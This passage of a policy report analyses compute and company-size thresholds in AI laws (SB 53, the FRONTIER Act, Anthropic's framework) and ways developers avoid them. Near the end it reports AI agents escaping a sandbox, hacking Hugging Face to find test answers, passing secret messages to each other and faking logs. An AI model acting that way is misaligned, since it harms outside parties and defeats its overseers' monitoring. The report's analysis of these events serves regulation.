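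Concern about conflicts of interest drew the second-highest agreement of all 98 statements. A company that tests its own model decides how hard to try, and a weak effort can produce a reassuring result without anyone lying. The experts also agreed, at 1.44, that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold. They preferred to have accredited outsiders (an average of 1.28) rather than the companies themselves (0.79) check whether a system has crossed a threshold.

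General benchmarks offer some protection here because customers read them too. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that a developer that deliberately did badly on MMLU-Pro to escape regulation would also make its product look weak. Tests of whether a model can help make a weapon don't offer this protection, since few customers will choose a model for doing well on them. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that if officials use the developer's stated method and get a substantially higher score, the officials' score should count. That would require a regulator with its own testers and access to the model.

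## Should the line be drawn around companies as well as models?

Compute totals and test scores describe a single model. A law can also set thresholds for the company that trains the model, as the American state laws do when they reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Some people would go further and use company size alone to determine who falls under the rules.

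### The case for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest argument for drawing the line around companies. Under entity-based regulation, a law applies to a company because of a feature of the company, such as its spending. The paper's sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

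The main argument for covering companies as well as models is that a developer can cause serious harm in ways that have little to do with any one model. It might fail to protect a secret training method that a hostile government then uses to build powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example a capable agent with no specialist knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model trained on unpublished data about them. If the weaker model is below the compute threshold, a law that covers only large models would not apply to it.

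Another gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. Many duties in current laws begin when a developer releases a model, but a company can use its strongest model before then to write code, do research or, in one of the paper's examples, trade on financial markets. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, which makes sense because a pill already made doesn't usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures. A bank's products can quickly become dangerous if the bank is badly run, so much of banking law applies to the bank itself. AI developers seem closer to banks, since they continue to modify, run and secure their models after release.

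A company-level rule based on total spending also avoids some awkward questions about what to count. One is whether repeated work counts when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. Another is whether a model below the threshold should be covered if the company trained it using a much better algorithm invented by a model above the threshold. A compute rule needs precise answers to these questions, and different states may answer them differently.

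A rule that applies to companies also doesn't have to define a "new" model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found in their models, and report major decisions in between.

Finally, a company would struggle to keep its spending under a threshold without changing what it does. A developer can sometimes bring its compute total below 10^25 FLOP just by publishing its synthetic data, but a laboratory that spends $5 billion a year has no similar way to get below $1 billion. It could try to split the spending across several companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

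### Small firms, and what revenue measures

The most serious objection to a threshold based on company size is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. A well-funded start-up can afford a 10^25 FLOP training run, and a specialised biological model can cost far less to train. As dangerous abilities get cheaper to develop, more of the firms that have them will fall below any such threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They reply that someone will still have to investigate the risks that the leading firms themselves pose, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. Congress could also let a regulator designate risky small firms individually, though its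 attempt to do this with non-banks is not encouraging.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a model can do, since a laboratory can train an advanced model before it has sold anything. In California, a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales would be a "large frontier developer" if it trained one model using more than 10^26 FLOP, while a more experienced AI laboratory with $400 million in sales would not.

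Spending on AI is a better guide, because it pays for the chips and researchers that make models more capable, and it starts before the revenue does. But the law has to define which spending counts. A draft statute by Ball counts only spending that standard accounting rules recognise and that goes mostly to frontier AI research, and it excludes general overheads. The federal bill described below counts spending regardless of its accounting treatment, and includes money spent on security and evaluation. That gives a company just below the threshold a small reason to cut safety spending, a problem that the EU's compute guidelines avoid.

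The Institute for Law & AI's *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* favour thresholds based on compute, combined with other measures, over developer-level thresholds for now. The institute wants a threshold that is clear, measurable, verifiable and related to the risk, and thinks compute fits best despite its faults.

Revenue is probably easier to verify than compute, at least for listed companies, whose auditors check it every year. That matters in California, where the annual review of SB 53's definitions must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A private company's AI spending would be about as hard for outsiders to check as its compute.

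### Three ways to combine the tests

Few lawmakers have proposed using company size alone. The three most important American designs combine it with compute, an approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan call a possible intermediate step.

California's SB 53 has two tiers, a lower one based on compute alone (10^26 FLOP) and an upper one that adds a $500 million revenue test.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a single tier, covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $500 million threshold would rise with inflation. Because only revenue from AI counts, the supermarket chain would be exempt unless it spent heavily on AI research. The framework includes no method for calculating the AI revenue of a company such as a search engine,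 which might use AI to sell more advertising.

Developers that meet both conditions would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results, issue a risk report at least every six months, and have an independent evaluator review the report. These testing requirements are much stronger than any in SB 53.

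The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has three tiers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
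| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continually whether its safety measures are adequate |

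A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, and both tests include its affiliates. The bill's $1 billion spending threshold is much easier to reach than the $1 billion in Anthropic's framework, because it covers three years instead of one. A developer that spends $400 million a year on AI would meet the bill's spending test for the large tier but fall well short of Anthropic's.

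The lowest tier requires disclosure but no testing. A developer's report on a new model must include any risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework, but only large developers need one. In the top tier, the verifier must report at least every six months and consider models that the company uses only internally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model from a developer in any tier if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

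### How four invented developers would fare

Suppose these four companies have had the same finances for three years:

- A large laboratory earns $20 billion a year, spends $30 billion on AI and has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP.
- A well-funded firm has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A start-up earns $10 million a year, spends $200 million on AI and has trained one big model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.
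- A phone maker earns $50 billion a year and spends $3 billion on general-purpose AI, but its largest model, which has to run on a phone, took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The last column applies the sample $1 billion trigger from Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper.

| Developer | SB 53 | June 2026 framework | FRONTIER Act | Spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Upper tier | Covered | Very large | Covered |
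| Well-funded firm | Lower tier | Covered | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Start-up | Lower tier | Not covered | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Phone maker | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

All four designs cover the large laboratory, so the differences are in the other rows.

The well-funded firm has spent $6 billion in three years, six times what the FRONTIER Act requires for the large tier. But it stays in the lowest tier because it has not earned $50 million, so the Act does not require it to have a safety framework or an auditor. A firm that planned to sell nothing until it had built a superhuman system could stay in that tier for as long as investors kept funding it.

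Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test from the large tier. Changing "both" to "either" would be a worse fix. Since $50 million over three years is only about $17 million a year, many developers that spend far less than $1 billion would need a yearly audit.

Conversely, the start-up's model is twelve times over Anthropic's compute line, but nobody would have to test it because the company is too small for the framework to apply. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act at least require the start-up to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. It seems better to place a light duty on every developer above a compute threshold, and heavier ones on the biggest companies, than to exempt a small company with a very large model.

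Whether the law should cover the phone maker depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to find dangerous models, supervising a company whose models are all small mostly wastes officials' time. The argument for covering the phone maker is that a company with $3 billion a year to spend could train a much larger model quite quickly, or run hundreds of small ones together as a team of agents.

### Would 10^25 sweep in start-ups?

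Anthropic's compute threshold attracted little public attention until October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

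He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's argument that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models. He argues that compliance costs would therefore fall on smaller firms and independent developers, which are less able to absorb them than large laboratories.

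Sacks's figure for the largest models is plausible, but it doesn't apply to everything the leading companies sell. According to Sam McCandlish, a threshold at 10^26 would miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

If compute were the only test, Sacks would be largely right about start-ups, and many models would soon cross even a 10^26 threshold. An article on the legal site JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

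The June framework, however, already has the company-size test, which neither report of Sacks's remarks mentions. A start-up that spends $200 million a year and earns $10 million is exempt however much compute it uses. Sacks's point about compliance costs is a good reason to have such a test.

The leaked draft is less certain to have the same test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". If the bill keeps the framework's scope, the charge that it would cover most of Silicon Valley is wrong for now. The charge is fair if the draft kept the 10^25 line but dropped the company test.

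Sacks's argument is stronger with the word "eventually", because the revenue threshold would rise only with inflation, while AI companies' revenues have been growing much faster. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED pointed out that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could before long, since competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. Although young, those start-ups are hardly small companies.

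Coverage is more likely to grow by taking in successful software companies. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year from an AI coding tool and trains its own model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's framework would cover this company, but would not if the compute threshold were 10^26 FLOP. The framework also doesn't settle how to treat the company if it adapts another developer's open model, when the original developer used most of the compute. Officials could correct some of these problems in the annual review of the criteria that the framework would require.

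With a company test, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 has little effect on small start-ups. It mainly affects mid-sized companies and determines which of the largest laboratories' models need their own published safety documents. Anthropic would require such a document, called a system card, only for models above the compute line, but the six-monthly risk report would cover every model the developer offers to outside users. If the line moved to 10^26, a laboratory with one model above it would still have to discuss its smaller models in that report.

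### The leaked draft and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. They said little about whom it would cover and focused on what covered developers would have to do.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine a laboratory and its models and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

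The evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would license the verifiers that the largest developers it covers have to hire. Hashim also objects that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

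Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, but that the draft's weaknesses outweigh these strengths.

The draft falls short of Anthropic's own framework in at least one respect. The framework opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals, which included steps to raise evaluators' standards and stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The draft would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators.

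If the draft overrides state law and has the same scope as the framework, the hypothetical start-up would lose its duties under SB 53 and gain no federal ones, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears. The FRONTIER Act would override nearly the same state rules, but its lowest tier would still cover the start-up.

Anthropic has conceded part of the criticism. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said in October that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his staff had gone beyond the task by writing a complete document, and that he had not read it. He also called its wording on state law too broad, but said that Anthropic's position on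 regulation had not changed. The company presumably still supports a compute threshold of 10^25 with a company-size test.

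## How do developers avoid thresholds, and which rules prevent it?

Wherever a legislature sets a threshold, some developers will find it cheaper to stay just below it than to cross it. How many do so depends on how much compliance costs, how much a bigger model would earn, and how easily a developer can lower the figure used for the threshold without making the model worse.

### When it pays to stay below

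The economists Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem set out the standard analysis of a notch in a 2013 study of income tax in Pakistan. The tax rate on a person's whole income rose at certain thresholds, so someone who earned slightly more could take home less. They found a sharp cluster of taxpayers just below those thresholds and unusually few just above them.

A developer deciding how large a model to train faces a similar choice. It does better below the threshold when:

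extra profit from the larger model < added cost of compliance

Suppose that crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers duties that cost $5 million, and that each additional 10^24 FLOP adds $1 million in profit after paying for the chips, up to the size the developer would choose if there were no law. A developer that wants to use 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would earn an extra $3 million by crossing, which is less than the duties cost, so it stops at 10^25. A developer that wants to use 6 × 10^25 would earn an extra $50 million, so it crosses. The break-even point is 1.5 × 10^25. If every developer reasoned this way, models would cluster at 10^25, with none between 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25.

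Most of the Pakistani taxpayers who would have taken home more by earning slightly less didn't adjust. AI developers plan their training runs carefully and employ lawyers, so they would probably respond more to a threshold than the taxpayers did.

Good public estimates of the compliance cost are hard to find. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put it at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, but the draft Act then had no duties for general-purpose models. Comparing an assumed cost with a developer's budget is more useful. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a compliance cost of $5 million would be about 70 per cent of the cost of the chips for a final training run at 10^25 FLOP, 7 per cent at 10^26 and less than 1 per cent at 10^27. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $70 million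 to $290 million to develop. A company with that kind of budget has little reason to hold back a model to save $5 million.

Mid-sized companies are most likely to be tempted to avoid the threshold if they want to train a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP and have no other model above it. A company that already has one such model has paid for much of the staff and procedures that the next one will need.

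Developers have less reason to avoid the thresholds in the American state laws, because the duties are light for developers with less than $500 million in revenue and easily affordable for those with more. A company may still want to avoid the publicity or legal risk of being covered.

### Four kinds of avoidance

A developer can stay below a threshold by getting part of a model's ability from work that the rule doesn't count. It can also divide the work between several models or companies so that no single total crosses the threshold. It can use timing, for example by releasing a model before a duty takes effect. Where a test is the trigger, the developer can choose favourable conditions or make little effort to find out what the model can do. A model may also underperform in a test without its developer intending it.

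In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) are most concerned about the first kind, especially distillation. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained partly on the outputs of a stronger model, R1. Its widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training R1. The same accounting would lead a regulator to underestimate the resources used to develop a model, although no legal threshold was at stake in this case.

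Research cited in *Beyond Training* identifies four techniques for reaching frontier ability below a compute threshold. Three of them build on existing models, and the fourth uses more computation when the model answers. Developers have good commercial reasons to use all four, so deliberate avoidance is hard to recognise.

The laws now in force or about to take effect have some of the possible defences:

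| Defence | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds later training to the original run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combines related companies | Guidelines cover joint development | For revenue only | For revenue, and for groups acting in concert | Same as New York |
| Applies before training ends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looks at the developer's purpose | No, but the Commission can designate a model | No | No | No |
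| Gives officials or auditors access to compute records | Yes, with an exemption for some open models | No | No | Auditors only, at large developers |
| Checks compute against chip or cloud data | No | No | No | No |
| Protects whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Not in the Act itself | Yes |

### Adding up related work

The most direct defence against splitting a training run is a rule that adds the parts together, just as a bank must combine a customer's cash deposits over a day. All four laws add later training to the original run, so a developer can't train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, pause, and treat the next 2 × 10^25 as a separate project.

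The harder question is whether to count a stronger model that helped to train the new one. New York's original Act did so in effect. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed this provision when it adopted California's definitions. The legislature also replaced a test of the developer's total compute spending with the revenue test.

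The European position is unclear. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a parent model, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), they count the original model's compute for distilled or compressed versions, at least in deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A provider that relies on the exclusion takes some legal risk.

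Casper and colleagues would count all the resources a developer used to produce the final system, including parent models, data preparation and abandoned branches of training. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers aren't penalised for it, and resources that anyone can get for free. But they suggest still counting free resources that the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the threshold by publishing a half-trained model and then resuming training with a count of zero. A similar exception in the European rules would stop a developer from lowering its total by publishing its synthetic data.

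If parent models' compute counted toward the threshold, almost every small model that a large laboratory distils would need full testing, including weak ones built to run on phones. The student model in the earlier distillation example has a total of 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that went into its teacher would put it at nearly four times the European threshold. Requiring full testing for all these models seems excessive unless regulators offer an inexpensive way to show that a student did not inherit its teacher's dangerous abilities.

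Companies might also try to stay below a threshold by splitting the work of training a model between them. The state laws add affiliates' revenue together, but their definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that a "person" used or intends to use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert", and so does the Illinois bill. Two companies that agreed to train one model in turns would probably count as one developer in those states. This is less certain in California, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't define "person".

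Moving training abroad is of limited use for avoiding thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that data centres could relocate to places with lighter rules. But the EU's duties apply to any provider that offers its model in the EU, and New York's cover models that operate even partly in the state, regardless of where they were trained.

### Counting from the start of training

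If a duty began only when training ended, a developer could avoid it by keeping the model permanently unfinished. The state laws prevent this by covering anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. The EU's two-week notice period likewise starts as soon as the provider knows that the model will cross the EU threshold.

Besides the delay that the revenue test gives fast-growing companies, developers can gain time by releasing a model before the rules apply. The European Commission gave models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, so a developer that released a model in July 2025 gained two years. Transitional periods like this are reasonable for old models, but they also give developers a reason to rush new releases.

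A developer might also keep its strongest model in-house. In the Commission's view, a model used only internally still counts as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses a model only for its own research could meet neither condition. The state laws partly close this gap by requiring reports on internal use.

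### Looking at purpose

A list of countable items will always leave something out. Tax law deals with this through general anti-avoidance clauses. A 2016 EU directive, for example, requires tax authorities to ignore arrangements that have tax avoidance as a main purpose and aren't genuine.

None of the four AI laws has such a clause. Among the state laws, SB 53 comes closest because it instructs courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. A judge could use this to reject an artificial reading of the compute count, but probably not to cover a model that is actually below 10^26 FLOP. The EU relies on designation, which requires the Commission to prove that a model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but not why the model is below the threshold.

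A purpose clause for AI would have to distinguish avoiding the threshold from ordinary cost-cutting, since a developer that finds a way to train with half the compute saves money whether or not there is a law. The dispute over BASF's chemical registration showed how hard it is for an agency to prove a company's motive when the company holds the evidence. Lawmakers could instead put the burden on the developer by requiring an engineering reason for any large item it leaves out of its compute count.

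### Records and audits

The European Commission requires providers to document the computing resources and energy used in training, and to give this information to its AI Office on request. The duty begins at about 10^23 FLOP, one-hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP testing threshold, so officials can inspect the figures of a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. But providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer could therefore avoid keeping the records needed to check its figures by claiming that its open model is below 10^25 FLOP.

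Illinois has a similar gap, because only large frontier developers need an auditor. A company that says its largest model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't need one, so no auditor checks whether it has wrongly left itself out. The audits in the FRONTIER Act have the same gap.

Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report, like a company's financial accounts. For each activity, the developer would state its purpose, the calculation behind the compute figure, and the evidence for any estimate or exemption. None of the three state laws requires this. A requirement would help most if it covered models somewhat below the threshold, where wrongly excluding some compute changes whether the model crosses it.

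Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should see how a company allocates its compute. They describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so auditors still have to take part of what a company tells them on trust.

### Checking against chips and cloud bills

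Cloud companies' bills offer a check that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its bills show 10 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak, they performed:

10^7 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well over the European threshold. The developer could reply that the chips ran at only 25 per cent of their peak, which gives 9 × 10^24, or that a third of the hours were used for experiments that it doesn't have to count. The bills can't show whether either claim is true, but a regulator can use them to decide which records to ask for next.

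*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records as usable now. It also describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. A customer could still avoid the warning by spreading the work over several providers. Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade. Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the meters would take another four years to become widespread, so regulators are unlikely to have them before the early 2030s.

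President Biden's executive order would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, a year before the order was revoked.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

Because outsiders see so little, an employee may be the person most likely to reveal a false count. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting violations, and require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting among that law's distinctive features, though the bill's wording closely followed California's. New York's Act has no such section, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to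 breaches of the AI Act.

California's SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection only to employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows how much compute a training run really used might not qualify. The engineer would still have some protection, because SB 53 leaves in place the state's general law protecting people who report lawbreaking.

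The penalties for lying vary. The three state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an understated compute total may not count as one. New York and Illinois can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its registration. That is $365,000 a year for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In the EU, a provider that gives the Commission misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million.

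A developer that would rather lie than train a smaller model will compare the cost of compliance with the likely fine. Suppose officials discover one false count in five. The maximum penalty for a violation in California, or for a first violation in New York or Illinois, is $1 million, so a false count would cost the developer $200,000 on average. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €1 billion up to €30 million, or €6 million on average. If compliance costs €5 million, only the EU's maximum fine is large enough to make honesty cheaper, and the Commission may impose less.

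### Looking for a cluster below the line

Economists would look for avoidance in the distribution of training compute. A regulator could do this by counting the models in narrow bands of compute, on a logarithmic scale, and fitting a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold. The curve would estimate how many models there would be near the threshold if the law didn't exist. Avoidance would show up as bunching, with more models than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above. In the example at the start of this section, the shortfall would run from 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

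The regulator would also need to rule out other causes. It could check whether the cluster appeared only after the law did, and whether a similar one exists at a figure with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25.

No published study appears to have found bunching in AI training compute, but there have been too few models to tell whether developers avoid the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models in April 2025 at about 30 above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. If the curve predicts four models in the band below the threshold and the regulator finds eight, chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in twenty. If it predicts 40 and the regulator finds 80, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The same study's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, which might be enough for a weak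 test.

Secrecy is the bigger obstacle, because researchers have to estimate the training compute of most leading models. If the estimates are off by up to a factor of two, a tight cluster at 9 × 10^24 FLOP will look like a spread from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, which hides the pattern. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP doesn't help either, since that includes models at 2 × 10^25, which are no sign of avoidance.

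The AI Office is in the best position to run such a study because it can request compute records for models on both sides of 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error, so a cluster in the reported totals might reflect convenient estimates rather than a change in how developers train their models. The American states can't run such a study because they don't collect compute figures from developers below their thresholds.

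## What should happen to models just below the line?

Wherever a law sets its threshold, some models will fall just below it, so the law also needs a way to deal with the dangerous ones. The problem became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and California officials said the incident did not have to be reported to the state.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke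 into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

### Which requirement the incident did not meet

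The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official there, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a committee chair, went through several of the law's thresholds, including those for deaths and damage, he said his office was still evaluating them.

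The definition of a reportable incident is the most likely obstacle. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, and nobody was hurt. The fourth kind has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, couldn't tell whether the agents had hidden anything. Mission Local has since reported the finding of METR, the AI evaluator, that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception.
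- This happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. KQED reads the law as excluding the evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably met this condition, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment and apparently never planned for an attack on a real company.
- The incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, since an attack with limited financial damage is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

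Governor Newsom's response also points to the definition. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he asks for advice on widening the definition to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". SB 53 uses that term only for companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, so he seems to regard the companies themselves as covered.

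It is still unclear whether the models were covered, because neither Snow nor the order gives the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or the stronger unreleased model that the agents also ran on. Only incidents involving a frontier model are reportable, so if both models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, however much harm they did. This is possible, given that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that line.

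State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. But SB 1047 also used a 10^26 threshold, so he may be assuming that the models were above it.

The compute threshold and the definition of an incident therefore need separate fixes. Widening the definition would not bring a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP over the threshold, and lowering the threshold would probably not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable.

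### What California's review recommends

The executive order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess four changes: adopting the wider definition, placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify the safety documents companies file, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company had already asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Under OpenAI's proposal, the serious incidents that developers must monitor for would include only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but could miss an agent that escaped and copied itself to a rented server without compromising anyone's confidential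 information.

The state published its recommendations on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow;
- require independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
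- require verified procedures for shutting a model down, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

The announcement uses the word "all", and its list of proposals contains no compute figure. Read literally, the baseline standards would therefore cover models below the line, including one that a two-person company adapts from a small open model. The legislature could make those standards very light, but it would then need another threshold to decide who has to pay for independent testing.

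None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The state can sue regardless of how much compute was used to train a model, but usually only after the damage is done.

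### When a test below the line is worth its cost

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require tests for a group of models just below the threshold. Testing is worthwhile when:

p × H × q > C

Here p is the chance that a model in the group is dangerous, H is the harm avoided if testing leads to prevention, q is the chance that it does, and C is the cost of testing one model.

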